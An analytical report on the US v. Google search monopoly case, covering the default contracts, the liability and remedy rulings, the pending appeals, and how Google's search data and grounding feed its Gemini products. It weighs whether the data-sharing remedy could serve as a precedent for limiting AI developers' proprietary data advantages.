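# The Google search data remedies as a precedent for limiting AI developers' use of proprietary data

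## The Google search case and where it stands

The US Department of Justice and eleven states filed *United States v. Google LLC*, an antitrust case about internet search, in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had broken the law to keep its monopoly. In 2025 he ordered the company to loosen its contracts and give rivals some of its search data. Those rivals may include companies that make AI chatbots. Google has appealed both the ruling and the remedy, and the government has appealed one point on which it considers the remedy too weak.

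Companies that train the largest AI models also hold data that nobody else has, so the order is an obvious precedent to consider for limiting that advantage. Its strength as a precedent depends on what Google did wrong, which had less to do with data than one would expect from the remedy.

### What Section 2 forbids

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, makes it illegal for a company to protect a monopoly by shutting rivals out. Lawyers call this monopoly maintenance. Having a monopoly is legal in itself, so a company that gains nearly all of a market through a better product or luck has not broken the law.

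Plaintiffs must prove that the company has monopoly power in a market the court can define, and that it kept that power through something other than "competition on the merits" (a better product, a lower price or sharper business sense). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes the test that Judge Mehta used for the second requirement, under which conduct counts if it "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to the monopoly. The plaintiffs did not have to show that Google would have lost its monopoly without the conduct. Google disputes this fairly forgiving standard of causation on appeal. Once plaintiffs have met the standard, the company can still avoid liability by showing that its conduct benefited competition.

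The brief is one side's argument, of course, though for the findings its authors cite the judge's opinions page by page.

### The default contracts

A general search engine is a service such as Google or Microsoft's Bing that answers queries on any subject from an index of the web. Most people search from the bar at the top of a browser or the search box on a phone's home screen, which sends the query to whichever engine the browser or phone maker has preset. Under a default contract, a search company pays a browser maker, device maker or wireless carrier to preset its engine. Users can switch, but Judge Mehta found that they rarely do and that many do not know there is a default.

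Google's contract with Apple shows how these deals became more restrictive. Google at first licensed its search engine to Apple without asking for exclusivity. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default search engine in the Safari browser. Apple asked in 2009 and again in 2012 for the option to choose another default and keep its revenue share, but Google refused both times. By 2022, Google was paying Apple $20 billion a year.

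Google made two kinds of agreement with Android phone manufacturers such as Samsung and Motorola. The first gave them a free licence to Google's apps, including the Play Store, which an Android phone can hardly do without. In exchange, they put Google's search box on the home screen and preloaded Chrome, which also uses Google as its default search engine. The second paid them a share of search revenue if they did not preinstall or promote a rival search service. Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile signed revenue-sharing deals with the same restriction. Manufacturers and carriers could in theory decline the money, but none did. By 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year across all these contracts, almost four times the rest of its spending on search.

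### What the court found

Judge Mehta found that Google had monopolies in two markets, general search services and general search text advertising. Google had 89% of US general search queries, and nearly 95% of those on mobile devices. Bing, in second place, had about 6%. Google also had 88% of the market for general search text ads, the paid links that look like ordinary results. It set its ad prices without considering what competitors charged, which the judge took as direct evidence of monopoly power.

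The judge then considered how Google had kept its monopolies. About half of all US queries went through browsers and phones on which Google was the default search engine by contract, so rivals could not compete for those queries through default placement, the most effective channel. He rejected Google's argument that it had won the contracts in open competition, finding that its partners renewed "without genuine consideration of an alternative" because leaving would have cost them too much.

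Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised money and built its own web index, which could answer 60% of queries. But it closed within four years of launching, in part because it could not get efficient distribution. Venture capitalists came to treat search as a "no fly zone". Apple had the capacity to build a search engine, but the $20 billion a year it received from Google gave it a reason not to.

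The contracts also kept data from rivals. Search companies use what people type and click to improve their results, so a search engine that gets fewer queries produces worse results and then attracts even fewer queries. The judge counted this loss of data among the contracts' harms to competition.

But he did not hold that collecting the data was unlawful. Every search engine keeps such records. The government's own lawyers stress that he agreed with Google that conduct does not become exclusionary simply because a competitor cannot win more of the market. Google violated the law through contracts that locked competitors out of the main route to users for years at a time, and its lead in data was partly a result of those contracts. If Google had gathered the same queries only because people preferred it, the court would have had no Section 2 violation to remedy. The same could well be true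 of an AI developer with a large, exclusive store of data.

### From the complaint to the judgment

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020. A second group of 38 states and other jurisdictions, led by Colorado, sued the same year, and the court joined the two cases. The trial lasted ten weeks in the autumn of 2023, and 48 witnesses testified in person. The court heard closing arguments in May 2024 and issued its liability ruling on 5 August 2024.

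The court considered remedies in a separate stage, with its own evidence. Antitrust remedies can be structural, which make a company sell part of itself, or behavioural, which tell it how to act but leave it whole. The government wanted both kinds, including a forced sale of Chrome. Judge Mehta heard three weeks of evidence and then closing arguments in April and May 2025, and on 2 September 2025 he issued a 223-page opinion that refused the sale. He allowed Google to keep paying for default placement but ended the exclusivity. He also ordered Google to share certain data with rivals and to supply them with search results and ads to show their own users, an arrangement the industry calls syndication.

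All of these orders are behavioural, but data sharing, like a sale, is hard to reverse. Once a competitor has a copy of the data and has built on it, an appeals court cannot easily restore the earlier situation. Much of the dispute since then has been about this difficulty.

The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025. Its term is six years, according to PPC Land's *google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that the ban on exclusive contracts covers Gemini, Google's AI app, as well as Search, Chrome and Google Assistant.

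### Who is appealing what

Google filed notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 against both the 2024 liability ruling and the 2025 remedy (MLex, *Google to appeal ruling in US DOJ's search monopolization lawsuit*, 2026). The case is now before the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Google's central claim, in its opening brief, is that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). It says Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, chose Google because their users liked it best and because it earned them the most money.

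Google's appeal contests only parts of the liability ruling, according to its opponent, the U.S. Department of Justice. The department writes that Google disputes how the judge defined the market for general search, but does not deny having monopoly power if that definition is correct. For text ads, Google accepts the market definition but disputes that it has monopoly power. Among the findings about its contracts, Google challenges only those about its contracts with browser makers. The department argues that the liability ruling should stand on the Android and carrier contracts even if Google wins on the browser contracts.

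Google also challenges the remedy itself, both the orders to share data and syndicate results and the decision to let AI companies benefit from them. The D.C. Circuit will overturn a remedy only if the judge abused his discretion, and findings of fact only for clear error. It owes him no deference on questions of law, which may be why so much of Google's case is about legal standards. If the government loses on liability, the whole judgment will be overturned, including the data-sharing order. The court could also uphold the finding that Google broke the law but strike down the data order alone, which would tell us more about the order's value as a precedent than a loss on liability would.

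The government and the states filed their own notices of appeal on 3 February 2026. They are asking only for a ban on Google's payments for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that, without the ban, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Neither has appealed against the refusal to order a sale of Chrome, so a break-up of Google is not before the D.C. Circuit.

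The court has drawn a crowd of outside briefs. OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla, Samsung and the search company DuckDuckGo have all filed.

### Timetable and stay

The government and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to give the appeals priority and to hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government's final brief, filed on 21 October, is marked "oral argument not yet scheduled", so 9 December was still only a request at that point. When Google appealed, Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported that the court usually takes about a year from notice to decision. That would mean a decision in January 2027, which looks optimistic because argument will not take place before December.

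Along with its notice of appeal, Google asked Judge Mehta for a partial stay, which would pause some of the orders until the appeal is over. In a filing that PYMNTS quotes, Google told him that in the meantime it would do "everything short of turning over its data" and syndicating its results and ads.

He denied the request for now on 7 May 2026. He reasoned that the sharing was still months away and that "neither the court nor the parties have any concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), he required the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any Qualified Competitor, the judgment's term for a rival certified to receive the data and results, gets access. Google can then ask again.

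That ruling left every part of the judgment in force. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but as of late May Google had not had to share any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The Technical Committee, five experts who help the plaintiffs enforce the judgment, had yet to work out licence terms and privacy safeguards, and the criteria for which companies qualify to receive data were not settled.

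The disputes over detail have continued. Law360's case timeline, *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. GOOGLE LLC*, reports that Judge Mehta sided with the government in February on the committee's pay and terms of service, and in June limited Google's access to information that would-be rivals submit to the committee. Google has also complained to him that the enforcers want measures that go beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. At a hearing in April, the judge wondered aloud whether changing technology would force him to revise the order.

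### The data that AI developers hold

An AI developer's data are more varied than a search engine's. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Gemini, first learns from pretraining data, a large body of text, code and other material, much of it from the public web. Developers then shape the model with post-training data, which are examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's replies, and practice tasks that a computer can grade. Once the model is in use, it generates usage data, which are records of people's conversations and work with it. Of the three kinds, usage data are the most similar to Google's logs of queries and clicks.

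Grounding is a technique in which a model retrieves current documents, often through a search engine, and bases its answer on them. A chatbot that can do this competes with search engines for some questions, and it also needs something like a search index. An AI company can therefore have a use for Google's search results even if it doesn't need Google's help to train its model.

Judge Mehta had found that Google held a monopoly in a defined market, and there were contracts he could change. A court may find neither in a case against an AI developer that scraped, bought or commissioned its training data and collected the rest from willing customers. The developer will also have trained its models on the data by the time anyone sues. Can orders written for the Google case limit what AI developers gain from data that only they hold?

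## How search data improves search and feeds AI products

Google's lead in search data grew through a loop. Default contracts bring in queries, and people's clicks show Google which results were useful. Google uses those records to improve its search engine, which attracts more users and advertisers. It then spends part of the advertising money on the next default contracts. Judge Mehta's liability ruling, *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024), describes this loop as a type of network effect, meaning that the service improves as more people use it.

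Some of Google's search data now also helps its AI products, but the evidence that this data improves search is much stronger than the evidence that it gives Google an advantage in AI.

### From one default contract to the next

Google's contract with Apple covered 28% of all US queries. Its contracts with Android manufacturers and carriers covered 19.4%, and those with Mozilla and other browser makers covered 2.3%. Together, these contracts covered about half of US queries. Another 20% came through Chrome on devices where people had downloaded it themselves, and Google is the default there too. Much of the remaining 30% also went to Google, for instance from people who typed in its web address.

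Many of these people would have used Google anyway, so the contracts brought in fewer queries than they covered, though it is hard to say how many fewer. When Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox in 2014, most users switched back to Google. Google also has 80% of searches on Windows computers, although Microsoft makes Bing the default in its Edge browser. But Edge users do about 80% of their searches on Bing. Google estimated in 2020 that if Apple chose another default, it would lose 60–80% of its queries on Apple's mobile devices and $28.2–32.7 billion in net revenue. Judge Mehta concluded that people abandon a default they find poor or unfamiliar and keep one they are content with. Defaults were therefore worth more to Google than they would have been to a weaker search engine.

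Google receives nine times as many queries as all its US rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It also receives a wider range of them. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, examined 3.7 million different phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing over seven days. He found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. On mobile devices, the figures were 98.4% and 1%.

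Most of the difference lies in rare queries, which search engineers call the long tail. These make up about a third of Google's searches and 90% of its distinct queries, according to a Google document cited in Judge Mehta's remedies ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Bing and DuckDuckGo testified that they struggle with queries they have rarely or never seen.

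For each query, Google records which results the user clicked, how long they hovered over others, and whether they came back to the results page and how quickly. Someone who returns after two seconds probably did not find what they wanted. Google uses these records at every stage of search:

- **Crawling.** A search engine's software collects copies of web pages and must keep returning for new versions. Click records show which sites are popular, which helps Google decide what to collect and how often to return. The *New York Times* needs more frequent visits than a little-read site.
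- **Indexing.** Queries show Google which subjects its index has to cover. Google also sorts pages into tiers by how fresh they need to be, and rebuilds the fresher tiers more often. Clicks matter less here than queries do.
- **Interpreting the query.** When people misspell a word and then retype it, Google can use the pair to correct the next person's mistake. A search for "us open" probably refers to golf in June and tennis in September, so Google also needs recent data.
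- **Ranking.** Past clicks help Google decide which pages to put at the top.

The records also improve advertising, because they show which ads people click and which they scroll past. Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021. Better data accounts for only part of that increase. Judge Mehta found that Google also used its monopoly power to raise the price of text ads, often by 5–15% at a time, so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal changes in auction prices.

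Google then spent part of this revenue on the next default contracts. Judge Mehta illustrated the effect on competitors by imagining a new company trying to win the default in Firefox, which has few users. The company would have to match Google's search quality, earn as much from ads, and promise to compensate Mozilla for any revenue lost by switching. This would cost billions of dollars, and the company would have to improve its results without the users whose clicks would help it do so.

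### What GLUE and RankEmbed do

Judge Mehta ordered Google to share the user-side data behind two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. The two systems use that data in different ways and need very different amounts of it.

GLUE is essentially a huge table of past searches. It records the wording and language of each query, the user's location and device type, what Google showed in response, including links, images and maps, and what the user did next. It also stores Google's interpretation of the query, such as spelling corrections and the most important terms. GLUE includes data from Navboost, an older system that covers only ordinary web links.

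Navboost memorises how many clicks each page gets for each query. If most people who type a certain phrase choose the same page, Google can move that page up for the next person. This works well for common queries but helps little with queries that nobody has typed before. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of data from users worldwide, as much as Bing collects in over 17 years.

RankEmbed was partly a response to the gaps that memorising leaves. It is a deep-learning model, which finds patterns in large datasets without engineers specifying them. It represents queries and pages as embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. A search for "car won't start in the cold" could bring up a page about weak batteries in winter, even if they shared few words. Google trains RankEmbed and its later version, RankEmbedBERT, on part of 70 days of search logs and on scores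 that human raters give to search results. The public version of the ruling omits the percentage of the logs used. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president of search, testified that RankEmbedBERT had a very strong effect on quality, especially for long-tail queries.

RankEmbed produces better results than Google's earlier ranking models and, according to testimony by former Google engineer Eric Lehman, needs only a hundredth of the data. Lehman also said that Google's newer ranking systems need about a billion examples, compared with up to a trillion for older ones. That is up to a thousandfold difference rather than a hundredfold one, perhaps because he was comparing different groups of models.

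A competitor could collect this much data far more easily than enough data for GLUE. If Bing needs 17 years to match 13 months of Google's data, it would need about three years to match all 70 days of logs, and less to match the part that Google uses. Bing would still see fewer rare queries in that time, and RankEmbed helps most with rare queries.

Large language models further reduce the need for user data. Google trained MUM, a language model it uses in ranking, on web text and some click data, and MUM roughly matched human performance on one of Google's quality measures. Google built the later models LaMDA, PaLM and PaLM 2 without user data. But it kept Navboost, which still does better on some tasks, such as finding fresh results, and is easier for its engineers to understand than a deep-learning system.

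Judge Mehta therefore found in 2024 that AI had not removed the need for user data, and he saw no reason to change his mind in 2025. Lehman expected user data to become less important over the next five or ten years but to remain useful. If Lehman is right, the data Google must share could lose some of its value before the six-year judgment expires.

### How much would more data help a rival?

Everyone at the trial agreed that user data has diminishing returns. Nayak testified that each additional piece adds less, although the total benefit "continues to increase a little bit". They disagreed about how much a competitor would gain from having as much data as Google.

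Google's computer science expert, Edward Fox, tried to measure this by experiment. He retrained several of Google's ranking systems, including Navboost and RankEmbedBERT, on roughly the amount of user data that Bing has, ran a sample of mobile queries through them, and had human raters score the results. If Bing's lower quality were due to its smaller supply of data, Google's results should have become much worse. Fox found that the difference in data accounted for only 2.9% of the quality gap between Google and Bing.

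The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the experiment little weight. Judge Mehta thought that if Google could manage with so much less data, it would have followed up on the finding and saved the cost of storing the rest, but senior search employees had never heard of the experiment. His objection is fairly weak, because Google would keep the extra data as long as it was worth more than the cost of storage, even if the benefit was small.

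His stronger objection is that Fox reduced the data used to train the systems but left their design unchanged. Google had developed that design over many years with far more data than any competitor had. Fox's experiment therefore measured what Google would lose if its data shrank today, which might be much less than Bing lost by never having had the data.

Hunt Allcott and co-authors studied market power in web search through a field experiment with desktop users and an analysis of Bing's queries. More than 38.7% of Bing's queries over 12 months in 2021 and 2022 were searches that people had made fewer than 100 times, so Bing had few past clicks to learn from for those queries. The researchers measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of users who click on a given result, and estimated that access to Google's click and query data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

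That improvement of about 5 percent would win Bing few users. Allcott and co-authors estimated that Bing's market share would change by roughly one percent, because they found that scale brings only modest benefits and that users respond weakly to better results. They called the market share estimate a "more speculative exercise".

Judge Mehta discussed the study in a footnote to his remedies ruling. He conceded that shared data may not do much for an established search engine like Bing, at least on desktop computers, which were all the study covered. Bing has default placement on Windows desktops, and its quality there is close to Google's. On mobile devices, Bing has 1.3% of queries and is far behind in quality, so he thought the same data might help it more, though he did not estimate how much. Fox's experiment did use mobile queries and found very little effect, but Judge Mehta had already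 discounted it.

He also expected smaller companies to benefit more than Bing. Douglas Oard, an expert witness, had testified that a search engine with very little data improves at an increasing rate as it gets more, until returns begin to diminish. DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, said that Google's user data would probably speed up his company's work on its own index by years. His company would receive the data, so he may be overstating the benefit, but his estimate is consistent with Oard's testimony.

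The study and the court both found that data improves search. The court's finding concerned more than a decade of lost queries across the whole market, while Allcott and co-authors estimated what one large competitor would gain on one kind of device.

They do differ on what sharing the data would achieve. The loop depends on people moving to a search engine when it gets better, and Allcott and co-authors found that few do. Some of Judge Mehta's own evidence supports this. He found no sign that people compare search engines before choosing one. Microsoft believes that AI has helped it close the quality gap with Google on desktop, yet Bing has not won a new default contract or, as far as the judge knew, any market share. If better results alone don't attract users, a competitor will need better distribution as well as Google's data.

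### How search results reach Gemini

The clearest connection between Google's search data and its AI products is grounding. A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, and it sometimes makes up facts. Grounding reduces both problems by giving the model search results to work from. The chatbot turns the user's question into a search query, sends it to a search engine, and gives the results to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer from them, often with links. Because the model generally treats the results as true, their quality limits the quality of the answer.

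Google grounds its Gemini models with a system called FastSearch. It is faster but less accurate than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents and ranks them using signals from RankEmbed. Google trains RankEmbed partly on people's clicks, so user data indirectly influences which web pages FastSearch chooses and the answers Gemini bases on them. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, described FastSearch in her testimony, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia adopted her account as fact.

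Google gives other companies less material for grounding than it gives its own Gemini app. It sells grounding through Vertex AI, a service for its cloud customers, but gives them only information drawn from the search results, not the ranked results themselves. Google says this protects its intellectual property. The Gemini app uses the same service and also receives material that outside customers cannot get, including parts of the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of five billion people, places and things and the connections between them. Google made a custom arrangement to ground Meta's models in its search results but turned down a similar request from OpenAI. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI started building its own index because of quality problems with the search providers it used instead.

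The government also argued that Google limits access to protect Gemini. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), a list of facts that the government and the states wanted the judge to adopt, describes a request from Anthropic to ground its models in Google Search. According to the filing, Google recognised such access as a competitive threat while considering the request. The filing also quotes an internal presentation from October 2024, which noted that the Gemini app would keep getting "much richer search results" than Vertex customers. The quotation supports the finding that Gemini gets more than outsiders do, but it does not show that Google's reason was to protect Gemini.

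AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many Google results pages, also rely on search results. Google retrieves pages for the query, and a version of Gemini called MAGIT summarizes them. According to the government's AI expert, Gregory Durrett, Google also uses signals from GLUE to decide whether a query should get a summary.

### Does Google train Gemini on search data?

Whether Google trains Gemini on search data depends on what counts as search data. Google uses its copies of web pages in Gemini's pretraining. It takes them from the Google Common Corpus, a dataset it builds from Docjoins, its repository of public web pages that its crawler has visited. According to an internal document, Docjoins is much larger than Common Crawl, a public web archive whose latest release at the time had about three billion pages. Google's search business therefore gave it an unusually large supply of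 training text. Google uses clicks to decide which pages to collect, so clicks may have affected what that supply contains, but this is an inference rather than a court finding.

Judge Mehta found that Google does not pretrain its base Gemini models on records of what users searched for and clicked on. Eli Collins, a Google executive, testified that the company had considered doing so and decided that the benefit was too small to justify it. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said that their companies' base models are not trained on such data either.

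The government had claimed otherwise. Its main example was Aquarium, a dataset that Google used in pretraining and that the government classed as user-side data. But elsewhere in the same filing, the U.S. Department of Justice describes Aquarium as questions and answers derived from web documents in Google's index. By that description, Aquarium does not contain records of what users did.

The government also cited documents about using search quality signals in pretraining, for example to give more weight to reliable pages and less to spam. Google derives some of these signals from clicks, so this is a more plausible way for clicks to affect a model. But the documents mainly show that Google discussed and approved the idea. They do not establish how far Google carried it out, or whether Gemini improved as a result.

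The evidence is better for post-training. Judge Mehta accepted that Google uses some "Search data" to train MAGIT, the model behind AI Overviews. The government cited testimony from Phiroze Parakh, a Google employee, that Google trains its search-specific Gemini models on users' search sessions and on quality signals derived from their feedback. But Judge Mehta called the evidence "sparse" and said the government had never explained what kind of search data went into MAGIT, how much was used, or how much difference it made.

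The government also had not shown that search data gave Google better AI products than its competitors. Durrett testified that a better search index should logically lead to better grounded answers, but he did not claim that Google's products were superior. At the time of the remedies trial, the Gemini app had no clear lead in factual accuracy or other technical tests, and it was far less popular than ChatGPT. Google estimated in March 2025 that Gemini received about 140 million queries a day and ChatGPT 1.2 billion.

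Judge Mehta therefore refused to make Google share the data it uses to train its AI models. His reasoning is sound given the case the government made, but it doesn't settle how much search data helps Gemini. Gemini's performance also depends on its design, computing power and other training data, so search data could have helped it considerably without putting it ahead of its competitors. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without search data and comparing the results, and the government presented no such test.

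## How the court moved from unlawful contracts to data and AI

Google offered to drop the exclusive terms from its contracts, for its AI apps as well as for search, and argued that the law allowed nothing more. To order data sharing as well, Judge Mehta had to explain why a violation committed through contracts justified it, and why AI companies should get some of the data when the liability trial had not been about AI.

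He relied mainly on the government's earlier case against Microsoft. Microsoft had a monopoly in personal computer operating systems and blocked the distribution of Netscape's web browser and the Java programming technology because they might have made Windows less important. The trial judge ordered the company split in two. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit upheld much of the ruling against Microsoft but threw out the split and sent the case back for a new remedy. In *New York v. Microsoft* (2002), the district court instead made Microsoft disclose technical information to competitors, and the D.C. Circuit approved that order in 2004.

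### What a remedy can reach

Under the 2001 Microsoft ruling, an antitrust remedy must end the unlawful conduct, deny the company the advantages it gained by breaking the law, and keep it from monopolizing the market again. A judge normally starts by banning the conduct, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited Supreme Court decisions that allow further orders if each is a "reasonable method of eliminating the consequences of the illegal conduct". A judge may not use a remedy to punish the company, help one chosen competitor, or create as much competition as possible.

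The 2004 decision was the most useful precedent for data. Microsoft had to disclose interfaces and communications protocols, the technical details that other companies' software needs to work with Windows, even though keeping them secret had played no part in its violation. A court can therefore make a company share information it lawfully kept secret, if sharing helps undo the effects of its unlawful conduct. So it did not matter that Google had broken no law by collecting search data.

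A remedy also needs a factual basis, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated in the opinion that accompanied the final judgment. But the court also cited a Supreme Court rule that once the government has proved a violation, judges should resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour. These principles can conflict. Judge Mehta mostly relied on the need for evidence when deciding whether to impose a remedy, and gave the government the benefit of the doubt on the exact terms.

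### How user data became a fruit of the contracts

Judge Mehta identified three fruits of Google's violation: freedom from competitive threats, revenue, and scale. He used "scale" to mean Google's volume of queries and the user data that comes with them. Google admitted that the contracts had brought it extra queries, and he concluded that they had "directly and significantly contributed" to its lead in data.

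Google replied that Judge Mehta first had to determine how much of its data and revenue came from the unlawful terms. It cited the 2002 Microsoft decision, in which the court refused to treat Internet Explorer's success as a fruit of Microsoft's illegal conduct because the evidence did not trace it "entirely, or even in predominant part" to that conduct. Judge Mehta answered that the phrase came from a footnote about a much harsher proposal to make Microsoft give away the browser's source code. If it were a general rule, a monopolist could keep what it gained from any violation by pointing to some lawful reason for its success.

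Judge Mehta's answer is reasonable, since nobody can know how many people would have chosen Google without the contracts. But it means competitors will get more data than the contracts brought in, because Google's logs mix clicks from people who used a default with clicks from people who sought out Google, and he did not ask Google to separate them.

The judge required a fairly direct link between the contracts and each kind of data. For example, he refused to order Google to share its Knowledge Graph, because Google builds it mainly from websites, data feeds and information that businesses submit. The contracts helped make Google popular, and businesses send it their opening hours because it is popular, but he considered that connection too remote.

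He also had to explain why banning the exclusive terms would not be enough. Google would keep its lead in quality, and phone and browser makers would probably keep choosing it for that reason. He cited the main antitrust treatise, by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp, which suggests that courts may need more aggressive remedies where network effects protect a monopoly. The treatise mentions pooling user data among search engines.

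Judge Mehta's most recent support came from a case about Google's app store. In July 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an order that Google give competing Android app stores access to the Play Store's app catalogue and let people download those stores through Play. Google's unlawful conduct had strengthened the network effects that protected the Play Store, and the court held that a remedy could target those effects directly. Judge Mehta applied the same reasoning to search. However, the D.C. Circuit does not have to follow the Ninth, and a catalogue of other companies' apps is less sensitive than records of people's searches.

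### How strong the causal link has to be

To decide liability, Judge Mehta used a lenient causation test that the D.C. Circuit itself has called "rather edentulous", or toothless. Google argued that such a weak test could justify only a ban on the exclusive terms. For any further remedy, it said, the government had to prove that Google would have lost its position without those terms, and the government had not tried to estimate how many users or how much data competitors would have gained.

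Judge Mehta rejected this reading of the Microsoft case. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit told the lower court to reconsider the break-up, even though it knew nobody had proved that Microsoft would have lost its monopoly if it had obeyed the law. If that proof had been essential, the lower court would have had nothing to reconsider. Mehta also thought it impossible to work out how the search market would have developed over more than ten years without the contracts. Google's own economist, Kevin Murphy, testified that nobody could describe that alternative market precisely.

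Instead, he followed the sliding scale in *New York v. Microsoft*, under which a more drastic remedy needs stronger evidence of causation. A ban on the unlawful conduct needs the least evidence, data sharing needs more, and a forced sale needs the most. For a forced sale, the D.C. Circuit requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly.

He then reviewed his liability findings to judge how strong the evidence was. He thought it stronger than in the Microsoft case, because Google's contracts had kept out established search engines, while Microsoft had acted against products that might or might not have become competitors. Google's contracts also "froze" the market for a decade. But Google already had 80% of US queries in 2009, its search engine was the best, and Microsoft had been slow to move into mobile search. He concluded that the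 evidence was strong enough to justify some behavioural orders but not a sale.

That ruled out a forced sale of Chrome. Nobody had alleged that Google broke the law by making itself the default in its own browser, though Judge Mehta accepted that the default helps Google and that courts can sometimes order the sale of lawfully acquired assets. Over 80% of Chrome's users are outside the United States, the only country the case covered. Chrome also depends on Google's infrastructure for security, storage and updates. The government had not shown that its other remedies would fail without a sale, and its economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that selling Chrome would move only about 7% of the market to competitors.

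Another federal court has since reached a similar result in a separate case about the technology that places ads on websites. In September 2026, a judge in Virginia refused to break up Google's business and ordered a series of behavioural changes, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. The changes are meant to stop Google from favouring itself over competing ad technology companies. The Justice Department has left open whether it will appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

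### Is data sharing a sale in disguise?

Google argued that making it share data amounted to a forced sale, because sharing would take away much of the data's value. In the Microsoft case, the courts had reasoned the same way about a proposal to make Microsoft give away Internet Explorer's source code, which would have taken away much of the value of its intellectual property. This may be Google's best argument on the remedy, because Judge Mehta had already found the evidence too weak to justify a forced sale. If an appeals court classed data sharing as a forced sale, that finding would count against it.

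He rejected the comparison for several reasons. Google has to hand over the data that went into its ranking systems, but it keeps the systems, the signals they produce and the scores from its human raters. The data is also tied to the violation, whereas the Internet Explorer proposal would mainly have helped makers of other operating systems, whom Microsoft's conduct had harmed only indirectly.

The price is harder to defend. In *New York v. Microsoft*, the court let Microsoft charge a reasonable royalty because making it disclose its intellectual property for free would have amounted to a forced sale. Google may charge only marginal cost for its search index data, which is roughly what it spends to collect and supply the data. Judge Mehta said that there was no market from which to work out a commercial price, that Google had suggested no method for setting one, and that the order left out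 Google's most valuable ranking information. These are good practical reasons, but the D.C. Circuit could still see the price as a departure from the Microsoft remedy.

### How AI products came into the case

No witness at the 2023 liability trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. At the 2025 remedies trial, generative AI was central from the first witness. Judge Mehta brought AI into the judgment in two ways, which have different legal support.

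The judge limited the contracts that Google can make for its own AI products. The Supreme Court allows judges to ban conduct of the same type or class as the violation, so that a company cannot repeat it with a different product. Google accepted that this principle covered how it distributes the Gemini app and Google Assistant, and the parties disagreed only about the details.

Letting AI companies receive Google's data and search results was much more controversial. Google objected that the AI companies' products were outside the markets in the case and had nothing to do with the government's theory of liability. Judge Mehta again turned to *New York v. Microsoft*. The liability ruling in that case concerned middleware, software such as Netscape and Java on which other programs can run. By the time of the remedy, servers and networks had also become a threat to Windows, so the court extended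 the disclosures to them. It asked whether the new technology could work like middleware and had a reasonable chance of weakening the restraints Microsoft had imposed.

Judge Mehta thought chatbots met this test. Like search engines, they answer questions on almost any subject, especially when grounded in search results. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of AI chatbots. He doubted that established search companies could compete with Google for the Safari default, but thought companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity might. Google was merging the two technologies by adding AI Overviews and a chatbot-like AI Mode to its search engine.

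Google pointed out that the judge had earlier refused to treat Branch, a company with a related search technology, as a victim of Google's contracts. He replied that Branch's chief executive had said its product did not overlap with web search, whereas the evidence suggested that AI chatbots did.

This argument treats AI companies as possible competitors in search, and it fits the Microsoft precedent well. But Judge Mehta also wanted to stop Google's dominance in search from carrying over into AI. The U.S. Department of Justice had argued in a remedies brief that, without its proposals, Google would use its advantage in search to stifle competition in generative AI. The Microsoft court had also wanted to keep the effects of the violation out of a neighbouring market. Even so, this second reason is more vulnerable on appeal, because nobody has found that Google holds a monopoly in AI or broke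 the law there.

### Which AI products count

The parties then disagreed about how to define an AI product. The government wanted "GenAI Product" to mean any product or feature that uses generative AI, which would have included parts of Gmail, Google Photos and Google Drive. In its brief on the final judgment, Google (2025) argued that the government's definitions covered products unrelated to the relevant markets and contradicted the Microsoft rulings on forward-looking remedies. Google's own definitions were so narrow that they could have excluded its future products, or anything that was not a mobile app.

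Judge Mehta started with the government's definition of a GenAI Product and added a condition from Google's. One of the product's main functions must be answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. ChatGPT and Gemini clearly qualify, but a tool that only edits photos would not, however advanced its model. The definition depends on what people use a product for rather than the technology behind it, which follows from his reason for including AI.

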